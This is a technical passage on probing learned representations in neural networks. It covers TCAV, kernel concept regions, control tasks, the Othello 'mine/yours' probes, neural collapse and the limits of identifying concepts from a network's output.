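### Concept activation vectors

A probe can also test for a concept that is not among the network's output classes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart using their activations in one layer. In some experiments, about 30 pictures were enough. They defined the concept activation vector $v$ as the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the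 concept.

To find out whether the concept matters for a class $k$, they computed how the class score $f_k$ changes for a tiny step along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla_h f_k\cdot v.$$

If $S(x)$ is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, "striped" has a score of 0.8 for "zebra". This procedure is called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). In two ImageNet classifiers, it linked stripes to zebras, and Siberian huskies to dogsleds.

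Two sets of random photographs also produce a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and kept a concept only if its average score differed reliably from 0.5. Because each repetition gives a slightly different $v$, *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept vector as a random variable. The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a small change in $v$ can change the score a lot when the derivatives are close to zero.

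*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three further problems. Vectors for the same concept in different layers may have different effects, vectors for different concepts may overlap, and a vector may depend on where in the image the concept appears. The last problem arises easily in convolutional networks because Kim and colleagues gave the probe a separate weight for every position in the layer's maps. For example, a vector fitted to dogs on the left of the picture could miss dogs on the right.

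### When a concept forms several clusters

A network that separates its classes with flat boundaries need not do the same for a property that several classes share. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose its last hidden layer puts them at the four corners of a square:

| Animal | Position | Stripes |
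|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can cut off any one corner, so it can separate each class from the others. But the striped animals sit at opposite corners, as in the XOR example, so no line separates them from the rest.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a region. They measure how close a representation $h$ is to the examples with the concept and subtract how close it is to those without it:

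$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{n}k(h,h_n^{+})-\frac1N\sum_{n}k(h,h_n^{-}).$$

With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, the tiger's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.018 to the zebra and 0.135 to each of the others. Its $\rho$ is therefore $\tfrac12(1+0.018)-0.135\approx0.37$, and the lion's is $-0.37$. In practice, a support vector machine marks out the region with fewer comparisons. If the whole layer rotates, the region rotates with it, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on distances.

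A kernel probe applies a kernel classifier to a deep network's representation, so the probed concept has a direction in the kernel's feature space even if it has none in the representation itself.

They compared the two kinds of probe on three networks: one with two convolutional layers for MNIST's handwritten digits, one with three for heartbeats in electrocardiograms, and Inception v3 for 200 species of bird. For each concept, they trained the probes on 200 examples with it and 200 without, and tested them on 100 new ones. Their plots, which don't give exact accuracies, show that the kernel probe was substantially more accurate than the linear one, with the largest gap in the last layers. They printed figures for a second comparison, in which they calculated the share of each class that falls inside the concept's region, then compared this share and the TCAV score with the true share of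 images that show the concept.

| Data set | Concepts | Correlation with true share, kernel region | Correlation with true share, TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4, such as "loop" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 types of abnormal beat | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 112, such as wing colour | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours the kernel method for a reason that has little to do with the network. The share of a class inside the region is the share that the probe labels positive, so any accurate probe will match the true share. TCAV instead measures whether the concept would raise the class score. The heartbeat network has only two classes, so if only a linear layer and a softmax follow the layer under study, $S(x)$ has the same sign for every input, and every TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

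A linear probe was sometimes enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar looked for the five grades that doctors use for prostate cancer in a network that predicts deaths from the disease. The grades were not among the network's inputs, but a support vector machine with a linear kernel classified between 90% and 100% of new patients correctly.

### What it takes to separate the examples

Take $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, meaning here that no flat surface of lower dimension contains them all. Add a 1 to the end of each point's list of coordinates and stack the lists as the rows of a matrix $M$. This matrix is square and invertible, so the equation

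$$M\begin{pmatrix}w\\ b\end{pmatrix}=y$$

has a solution for every list of labels $y$. A linear probe can therefore separate the points whichever way someone labels them.

Many vision transformers have 768-dimensional representations. A linear probe on such a representation will generally fit 700 photographs perfectly, even with random labels. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how this ability declines as points are added. In 768 dimensions, a linear probe can separate all labellings of 769 points, over 99.9% of those of 1,400, half of those of 1,538, about 6% of those of 1,600 and fewer than one in 10,000 of those of 1,700. A Gaussian kernel has no such limit, as the section on fixed kernels showed.

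Only accuracy on new examples can distinguish a real regularity from a fit to random labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite Cover's theorem to explain why linear probes did worse in the later layers, which have fewer dimensions. But the theorem concerns the examples used for fitting, and they measured accuracy on new ones. Extra dimensions make a perfect fit easier without making it more likely to generalise. The four animals suggest a better explanation, which is that later layers gather each class into a cluster, so a concept shared by several classes becomes a set of separate clusters.

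Clusters also make a probe's accuracy on new images less convincing as evidence that the layer represents a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts associated with particular classes, so whether an image has a loop depends mostly on which digit it shows. If the layer has ten tight clusters, one for each digit, a flexible probe can learn which digits have loops and then label new images correctly. It could equally well learn any of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to label each digit as positive or negative. A linear probe could do the same if the layer has at least nine dimensions and the clusters are in general position. Fitting the probe without any 9s and then testing whether it detects their loops would be more convincing.

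### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes the same difficulty in language and proposes a way to measure it. A probe that predicts a word's part of speech may do well because the representation encodes grammar, or because the representation encodes the word's identity and the probe has memorised, for example, that "walk" is usually a verb.

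*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control in two steps. One first gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become a pronoun. One then relabels the whole text accordingly, with the same random label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is

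$$\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, to use invented figures, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the network represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. They compared probes to craftspeople, where Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

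Kernel probes need the same check. A sufficiently expressive probe may learn any task from the representations it receives (*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, 2023). A control task for the digits would give each digit a random label, shared by all images of that digit. If a kernel probe did as well on this task as on loops, its success on loops would show only that the layer separates the digits.

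Selectivity also has a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control, which made it the least selective of the probes compared. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that the control's random labels depend on the word, which the representation usually encodes, so control accuracy partly measures how well a probe can read information that the representation does contain.

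The control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

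### "Black" or "mine"

For a network that plays Othello, we can work out almost exactly what a nonlinear probe added. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves with a legal move, without showing it a board. The network has eight layers (Lee and colleagues incorrectly write seven) and 512 dimensions. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty.

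In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained weights and changed only the labels. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the stones of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), instead of black from white. The table gives the range of accuracies across the layers.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network | Trained network |
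|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 71–73% | 77–80% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 74–75% | 89–98% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | black, white, empty | not given | 62–75% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 34–37% | 91–99.6% |

The accuracy for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99% about halfway through the network. The wording matters so much because "black" is the XOR problem again, with "mine" and "Black to move" as the two inputs. Let $m$ be $+1$ for my stone and $-1$ for yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A stone is black exactly when $mt=1$, and a layer can have a direction for $m$ and another for $t$ without having one for their product.

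The low scores for black and white fit this account well. According to Li and colleagues, 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on $53+\tfrac12\cdot47\approx76\%$ of squares. The linear probes therefore probably detected little more than which squares had a stone. The nonlinear probe, a small network with its own ReLU, could compute the product of $m$ and $t$ itself. Much of the nonlinearity was thus in the probe, although Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. A support vector machine with a kernel of degree two could have done the same as the nonlinear probe, since its feature space contains the product.

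The untrained baselines in the two papers differ. Nanda and colleagues' 34–37% is lower than the 53% one would get by always answering "empty", so it seems to understate what a probe can read from an untrained network. The figures from Li and colleagues are a better guide. Judged against them, training the network improves a linear probe for black and white by only a few points, but improves a nonlinear probe by much more. A linear "mine" probe's 99% is also far above any of Li and colleagues' untrained results, although they didn't try these labels.

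Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the directions. To change a stone from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" vector for that square to the representation at every layer. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing ones. Over 1,000 positions, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a stone with the "empty" vector reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The more complicated method of Li and colleagues changes the representation step by step until the nonlinear probe outputs the desired label. It did about as well at changing colours, with an average of 0.12 errors. A curved boundary can therefore guide an intervention too, but the direction of the change then depends on the starting representation.

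The board state that probes read from the network does not explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler ways of finding a legal move when few squares are empty.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%. This supports the finding about readability but doesn't show whether two separately trained networks would have matching directions.

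### Three fingers and the digit 3

A linear probe needs only one boundary that works for all its examples. The form of the linear representation hypothesis that most interventions rely on also requires that changing the concept move every representation in the same direction. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in 46 trained vision models with ten concept changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and dog to horse. They divided the images for each concept into groups that look very different from each other, which they call regimes. For numbers, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

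Within each regime, they paired every image of a two with an image of a three whose representation was as close as possible, and averaged the differences to get a direction. Because every image belongs to exactly one pair, this average equals the mean representation of the threes minus that of the twos, regardless of the pairing. They took the cosine between this direction and individual differences, either in the same regime (leaving the tested pair out of the average) or in another one. They compared the results with those for random pairs of images.

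| Change | Better than random within a regime | Better than random across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The result within regimes requires only that the two groups of images have reliably different means, so it is less impressive than it looks. The tests across regimes are more demanding, and nearly half of them failed. In a vision transformer trained on labelled categories, eight of the 12 comparisons between number regimes were no better than random. Such a model can have one direction for "three rather than two" among digits and an unrelated direction for the same distinction among fingers.

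All 12 comparisons succeeded for a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. These significant results show that its directions for "three" are related across regimes, but the directions are far from identical. One can estimate the cosine between two regimes' directions by dividing the average cosine across them by the average within the regime being tested. The direction for digits has an average cosine of 0.26 on fingers, and the fingers' own direction averages 0.74, so the estimated cosine between the two directions is about 0.35. Going from fingers to digits gives 0.23 divided by 0.66, which is also about 0.35. The estimates for all six pairs of regimes lie between 0.15 and 0.4. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and unrelated directions in a space this large would usually have one within a few hundredths of 0.

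For every concept, models with more consistent directions within regimes also had more consistent directions across regimes. In those models, a direction from one regime also classified images from another regime better.

Dogs and horses gave the best results, even though their regimes included both photographs and sketches. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that this is because an animal keeps its shape when the style changes, whereas a 3 looks nothing like three fingers. This is encouraging for "dog", but the 99.3% figure is the share of results that were significant and doesn't measure how close the directions are. The direction also only separates dogs from horses, and one that separates dogs from everything else might behave differently.

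### Male and female gorillas

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, looked for concepts in a network trained without labels for them, such as whether a gorilla is male. They used DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, and a version of it trained further to recognise individual gorillas in the wild. The further training pulls together images of the same gorilla and pushes apart images of different ones.

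Linear probes could tell the sex of gorillas that were used neither to fit the probe nor in the network's further training, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. For adults versus younger animals, it was 0.89. On the gorillas used for fitting, the AUROC was 1.00, but this is much weaker evidence than the thousands of photographs would suggest. The images came from only 46 gorillas of known sex, and the network is trained to put each gorilla's images close together. If it does so perfectly, the probe is separating 46 points in 768 dimensions, which it could do for any labels. The test on new gorillas is the relevant one, but it included only 21 of them, so the 0.91 is rather uncertain.

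Nolting and colleagues tested whether the network uses the direction for sex. They shifted a photograph's representation in a middle layer towards the opposite sex, ran the rest of the network and checked which other gorilla the result most resembled. At a moderate strength, the shift changed the closest match from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of photographs, compared with less than 4% for shifts of the same length in random directions. Fewer than 1% of the shifted representations were unusually far from those of real photographs, so the effect wasn't just a result of distorting them. The direction for age worked less well, and had much effect only at strengths that did cause such distortion.

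Sex was about as easy to read from the original DINOv3, so the further training had not created the concept. The probe directions before and after the further training had a cosine of about 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.25 in the last. Probes from one version mostly still worked on the other, except near the output. The comparison goes back only to the pretrained model, so it doesn't show how well a probe could read sex from a network with random weights.

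The study also found that different search methods give different directions. In the later layers, logistic regression and a support vector machine found very similar directions. The difference between the mean representations of males and females, the kind of direction Sonthalia and colleagues used, reached an AUROC of only 0.77 for sex.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let the first compute $c+n$ and the second compute $n$, where $c$ is $+1$ for males and $-1$ for females, and $n$ is unrelated variation, such as lighting, with a standard deviation of 3. The means for males and females differ only along the first neuron, which by itself classifies about 63% of animals correctly. The probe direction $(1,-1)$ cancels $n$ and classifies all of them correctly, although the second neuron carries no information about sex on its own. This direction is 45° from the difference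 in means. The difference in means gives the average change in activations from female to male, while the probe direction best separates the two, so it isn't obvious which should be called the direction for "male".

A direction that generalises may still partly track something other than the concept. A support vector machine expresses $w$ as a sum of examples, so Nolting and colleagues could trace the sex direction back to particular photographs and parts of photographs. Young adult males, which are hard to tell from females, were four times as common among the support vectors as in the data. In photographs of mothers nursing an infant, some of the evidence for "female" came from the infant. In a second data set, of polar bears, two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could have learned to recognise those zoos' enclosures rather than the bears' sex.

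### The four tests

Linear probes read some concepts well, including ones that nobody labelled during the network's training. A kernel probe can read more, such as stripes spread over two clusters, but we need a control task or entirely new classes before we can infer much about the network from the probe's accuracy.

There is good evidence that training put the concept in the Othello network, because even a nonlinear probe is much less accurate on an untrained one. The last stage of training did not put the gorilla concept in its network, and whether the earlier stage did is unknown.

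The interventions on stones and on sex are the best evidence that the network uses a concept, because they change its output in the predicted way and, for the gorillas, much more often than random directions do. TCAV's derivatives are weaker evidence, since they describe only the effect of a very small step. Showing that a class lies inside a concept's region is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

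A linear probe with a length penalty has a unique $w$ for a given representation, but retraining the network can change that representation. Even within one trained network, the direction changed when researchers switched from digits to fingers or from logistic regression to a difference of means. None of these studies compared the concept's direction across networks trained from different random starts.

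## The last layer of a trained classifier

A probe is something a researcher adds to a network, but a classifier also has a linear probe of its own. Its final step gives every class $c$ a score,

$$z_c=w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c,$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation in the last hidden layer, and then picks the class with the highest score. Whether the network prefers "beagle" to "poodle" depends only on the difference between their scores, which measures the position of $h(x)$ along the direction $w_{\text{beagle}}-w_{\text{poodle}}$. If the network labels all its training photographs correctly, a flat boundary therefore separates every pair of classes in this layer. Label concepts are linear here because the architecture allows nothing else.

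The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the $w_c$, however, so there is no direction for "beagle" alone. Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_c$ adds $v\cdot h(x)$ to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A penalty on the size of the weights removes this freedom, because the weights are smallest when the $w_c$ add up to zero.

Flat boundaries between classes also don't guarantee a flat boundary for a concept that several classes share, as in the earlier example of the tiger and the zebra at opposite corners of a square. "Dog" is such a concept for a network trained on ImageNet, which has separate classes for dog breeds. Whether a flat boundary separates dogs from everything else therefore depends on how the classes are arranged.

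### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven data sets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the training error had practically reached zero. As training went on, they observed four trends, which they call neural collapse:

1. The representations of the training photographs in each class gather at their class mean.
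2. The class means, measured from the mean of all the photographs, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as wide as possible.
3. Each $w_c$ becomes proportional to the mean of its class.
4. The network comes to pick the class whose mean is nearest.

The size of the angle follows from the second trend. Let $K$ now stand for the number of classes, and let $m_c$ be the class means, rescaled to length 1. They add up to zero because they are measured from the overall mean. If every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, then

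$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_c m_c\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)\rho,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions. With three they are 120° apart, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine between any two class means is $-1/999\approx-0.001$ and the angle is 90.06°, so they are almost perpendicular. This arrangement, called a regular simplex, needs $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes. ResNet-50 has enough dimensions for ImageNet, with 2,048, but many vision transformers have only 768.

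Papyan and colleagues also proved that the third and fourth trends follow from the first two. For the usual training loss, they rely on an earlier theorem about a last layer trained by gradient descent on separable representations that stay fixed. For almost every such data set, the weights approach the solution of

$$\min\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_c-w_{c'})\cdot h(x)\ge1$$

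for every example $x$ of class $c$ and every other class $c'$. This is the support vector machine's problem extended to many classes, with the learned $h$ in place of the fixed $\varphi$.

The evidence for collapse is much stronger for training photographs than for new ones. The three ImageNet networks that Papyan and colleagues trained classified between 50% and 64% of the test photographs correctly. Under the fourth trend, a photograph at its class mean would be classified correctly, so in each network more than a third of the test photographs were not at their class means. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test data. In several of the paper's settings, stronger collapse in training was associated with worse performance on new data or new tasks.

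### A direction for dogs, or for any other 120 classes

ImageNet has about 120 classes of dog, depending on whether one counts wild dogs such as the dingo. Suppose that collapse is exact. The direction that best separates dogs from everything else then runs from the average of the 880 other class means to the average of the 120 dog means. In general, the gap between a group of $g$ classes and the rest, along the best direction for that group, is

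$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{(K-1)\,g\,(K-g)}}.$$

The gap is about 1 for a single class and 0.097 for the 120 dog classes together. So "dog" has a direction, but its gap is about a tenth as wide as a single breed's.

But the formula depends only on the size of the group, not on which classes it contains. A group of 120 classes chosen at random, even one that includes the beagle, the teapot and the school bus, has a direction with exactly the same gap. There are about $10^{158}$ groups of that size. The regular tetrahedron in the section on support vector machines, where the margin depended only on how many labels were positive, is the four-class case.

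The random group would do just as well on the four tests. If the representations of new photographs also collapse, a probe can use them to tell which photographs belong to the group. Training created the arrangement that makes this possible. Moving a representation along the group's direction raises the scores of all 120 classes by the same amount and lowers all the others, because each $w_c$ is proportional to $m_c$. A second run that collapsed exactly would produce the same arrangement, up to rotation and scale. The tests are therefore evidence about dogs only if "dog" does better than random groups of the same size.

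A sharper comparison is to fit the direction to 100 dog classes and the 880 non-dog classes, put the boundary midway between the two groups, and see where the remaining 20 dog classes fall. The table gives the results under exact collapse and in a hypothetical case where any two dog class means have a cosine of 0.1.

| Position along the fitted direction | Exact collapse | Cosine of 0.1 between dogs |
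|---|---|---|
| The 100 dog classes used in fitting | 0.0100 | 0.124 |
| The 20 dog classes left out | 0 | 0.115 |
| The 880 other classes | −0.0011 | −0.017 |
| Boundary | 0.0044 | 0.053 |

Under exact collapse, the classifier gives every omitted breed a score of exactly 0, as it would an omitted teapot, and labels the breed "not a dog". With a cosine of only 0.1, it classifies all 20 omitted breeds correctly, by a wide margin. This small departure from collapse has a large effect because so many breeds share it.

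Mistakes on new photographs can also provide evidence. Suppose a network misclassifies 30 of 100 beagle photographs, placing each at the mean of another dog breed. The direction for "dog" still accepts all 30. A random group of classes that includes beagle contains only about 12% of the other classes, so its direction would reject about 26 of the 30.

### What collapse leaves behind

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for departures from collapse by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane & dog", and training a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the standard measures, the training photographs collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

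To measure how much of the original labelling had survived, the researchers compressed each of the five clusters to two dimensions, used an algorithm to split it in two without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting ten groups. With the groups matched to the classes as well as possible, this classifier was right on over 93% of the test photographs, about as many as the same network trained on all ten labels. "Dog" could thus be read from the network even though no training label had distinguished dogs from airplanes. The network's final scores did not need to reflect that distinction, because both classes had the same label.

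In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each class at random, so that "dog" became two labels with no visible difference between them. Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end they formed 20, but the two halves of a class were still closer together than unrelated classes were. Dog breeds on ImageNet are a similar case, because many labels share the concept "dog", which has no label of its own. Breeds do look different, though, so their mean representations may not stay as close as those of random halves.

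The structure that survives reflects visual similarity. A network trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, such as "vehicles 1", mixed up bicycles with motorcycles but separated bicycles from buses, trains and pickup trucks. It also mixed up crabs with lobsters. A network trained on random groupings of the classes separated the original classes much better. A network trained with one label for all dogs might therefore fail to separate similar breeds.

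None of this is guaranteed in another network. Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and the weight penalty. They proved that it appears in a network with one hidden layer trained on four clusters of points that share two labels. The proof shows that training aligns the neurons more closely with the cluster centres than with the noise in individual examples, so clusters with the same label stay apart. The proof requires very high-dimensional inputs. In their example, a training set of 100 points needs inputs with nearly two million dimensions.

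A related question is what happens to a class that was absent from training altogether. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, analysed a network with one hidden layer after a single large-scale gradient step on all the data. With two training classes, the step adds a component to the representation that depends on the input only through its inner product with

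$$\beta=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,x_i,$$

which for classes of equal size is half the difference between their means. Two new classes separate well if they lie far out on opposite sides along $\beta$, and poorly if they lie on the same side. If a new class is perpendicular to $\beta$, the layer represents it much as it did before training.

For example, a network trained to tell cats from trucks might also separate dogs from buses, because dogs look more like cats and buses more like trucks. It would be less likely to separate dogs from horses. One gradient step in a shallow network is very different from the full training of an ImageNet classifier, but Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in realistic experiments. New classes usually formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same domain, and adding unrelated training classes didn't help.

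### Counting eigenfunctions

Since $h(x)\cdot h(z)$ is a kernel, it has eigenfunctions, as a fixed kernel does, but they change during training. In *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024) tracked these eigenfunctions in the last hidden layer and found that many networks come to rely on about as many of them as there are classes.

Exact collapse would produce this number. The kernel, which is the inner product of two representations measured from the overall mean, would then depend only on whether the two photographs have the same label. It would have $K-1$ eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues, each constant within every class. Adding a constant function brings the total to $K$.

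To count eigenfunctions in practice, Nam and colleagues turned their eigenvalues into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and computed

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 10 for ten equal shares and lower if some dominate. They did the same for the part each eigenfunction plays in the network's output. Both data sets in the table have ten classes.

| Network and data | Layers trained | Effective number in the layer | Effective number in the output |
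|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | all | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | all | 129.9 | 34.6 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | all | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | last only | 118.8 | 68.4 |

The classifier in the last row has a fixed kernel because its hidden layers keep their random starting weights. It and the network in the row above both fit the training digits perfectly, but the fixed-kernel classifier needs far more eigenfunctions. ResNet-18 came close to the minimum after only five passes through the data, well before the late stage of training in which Papyan and colleagues studied collapse.

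The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 is the exception. It reached high training accuracy with many more eigenfunctions than classes, and it did much worse than ResNet-18 on new photographs. All 512 of its eigenfunctions could express less than half of the true labelling. A fully connected network on MNIST reached the minimum within a few passes through the training data, so the exception comes from the combination of architecture and data. ResNet-18 also used more than the minimum when it was trained on only 1,000 photographs, and it reached the minimum with between 1,000 and 5,000.

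A small number of eigenfunctions is not evidence of meaningful concepts. Nam and colleagues also found that some networks with the minimum number performed poorly, and that others reached the minimum on random data. They conclude that the effect comes from the dynamics of training.

Identifiability also depends on the eigenvalues, because tied eigenvalues identify a space but no single direction within it. In the trained ResNet-18, the second to tenth eigenvalues were nearly equal. Kernel PCA is therefore least able to pick out a concept without labels in the networks closest to collapse. A shared concept can make one eigenvalue larger than the rest. In the hypothetical case of dog means with a cosine of 0.1, one eigenfunction takes the same value for every breed and another value for everything else, and its eigenvalue is about 15 times as large as any other. Someone without the concept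 of a dog could find that direction, and might well find it again in a second network.

### What the output determines

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a condition for when a property of the representation can be inferred from the network's output alone. The network is $f(x)=c(h(x))$, where $h$ is the representation and $c$ is now the whole final step. Many pairs $(h,c)$ can produce the same $f$. A property of $h$ is identifiable from $f$ exactly when it is the same for every permitted pair that produces $f$.

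The proof is short. If all the pairs for a given $f$ agree, their common answer is a function of $f$. Conversely, if the answer is a function of $f$, any two pairs with the same $f$ must agree. The result mostly restates the definition, but it shows that two disagreeing pairs with the same $f$ are enough to refute a claim of identifiability.

One such pair comes from adding an unused neuron, which, as the first section explained, changes the representation but not the output. Let the neuron's value $q(x)$ be 1 if the photograph was taken outdoors and 0 otherwise:

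$$h^q(x)=(h(x),q(x)),\qquad c^q(u,v)=c(u).$$

A probe can now read "outdoors" perfectly, so whether a concept is readable can't be identified from the network's output unless the permitted networks exclude such additions. Fixing the kernel excludes them, because the features can then change only in ways that preserve inner products.

Sevetlidis also compared networks that tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs whose background is either water or land. All started from the same pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

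| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy of a probe for the background | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 ± 1.4% | 88.7 ± 0.5% | 35.7 ± 18.9 |
| With a narrow bottleneck | 88.3 ± 1.2% | 82.1 ± 2.7% | 1.9 ± 0.4 |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy had very different representations, but they didn't compute the same function, so the experiment illustrates the criterion without testing it. Across runs of the ordinary method, the accuracy of the background probe hardly varied, while the number of dimensions varied by more than half its average. A concept can evidently be equally readable in every run even when the geometry around it differs.

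### Identifiable up to a linear map

The output determines much more about the learned representation if the final step must be linear and there are enough classes. Sevetlidis cites Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) on when learned representations are identifiable up to a linear transformation.

Suppose two networks have $d$-dimensional last layers $h$ and $h'$ and give every input exactly the same class probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of class $c$ and class 0 is the difference between their scores. For every $c$ and $x$, therefore,

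$$(w_c-w_0)\cdot h(x)+b_c-b_0=(w'_c-w'_0)\cdot h'(x)+b'_c-b'_0 .$$

Now choose $d$ classes for which the vectors $w_c-w_0$ are linearly independent, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $L$. Do the same for the second network to get $L'$. The $d$ equations become $Lh(x)=L'h'(x)+\text{constant}$, and since $L$ is invertible,

$$h(x)=A\,h'(x)+t,\qquad A=L^{-1}L'.$$

If $L'$ is also invertible, so is $A$, and the two representations are the same up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

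The argument works only if a $d$-dimensional representation has at least $d+1$ classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes, so at most 999 of the vectors $w_c-w_0$ are independent. The representation can therefore vary in at least 1,049 dimensions without changing the output, and an unused coordinate for "outdoors" could lie in those dimensions. With the five labels of Yang and colleagues, the output determines at most four of the 512 dimensions in ResNet-18, and the difference between dogs and airplanes can lie entirely in the rest. A vision transformer with 768 dimensions and 1,000 classes can meet the condition.

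The theorem also requires the two networks to agree exactly, which separately trained networks don't. If they agree only approximately, their representations can still differ a lot along directions in which the class weights barely differ, because $L^{-1}$ magnifies small errors there. But Godfrey and colleagues found that a linear map can join two separately trained image networks with almost no loss in accuracy, which suggests that the theorem describes real networks better than one would expect from its assumptions.

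Even when all the assumptions hold, $A$ can be any invertible matrix, so the theorem doesn't single out any direction. The table compares the properties left unchanged by every invertible matrix with those left unchanged by the rotations that a kernel allows.

| Property | Networks or machines with the same kernel | Networks with the same output and enough classes |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier can separate dogs from the rest | same | same |
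| Two changes, such as wolf to dog and lion to cat, are parallel | same | same |
| The angle between the directions for "dog" and "cat" | same | can differ |
| The direction along which the photographs vary most | same | can differ |
| What a single neuron responds to | can differ | can differ |

For example, the matrix that sends $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\,b)$ leaves "dog" at $(1,0)$ but moves "cat" from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, so the angle between them changes from 90° to 45°.

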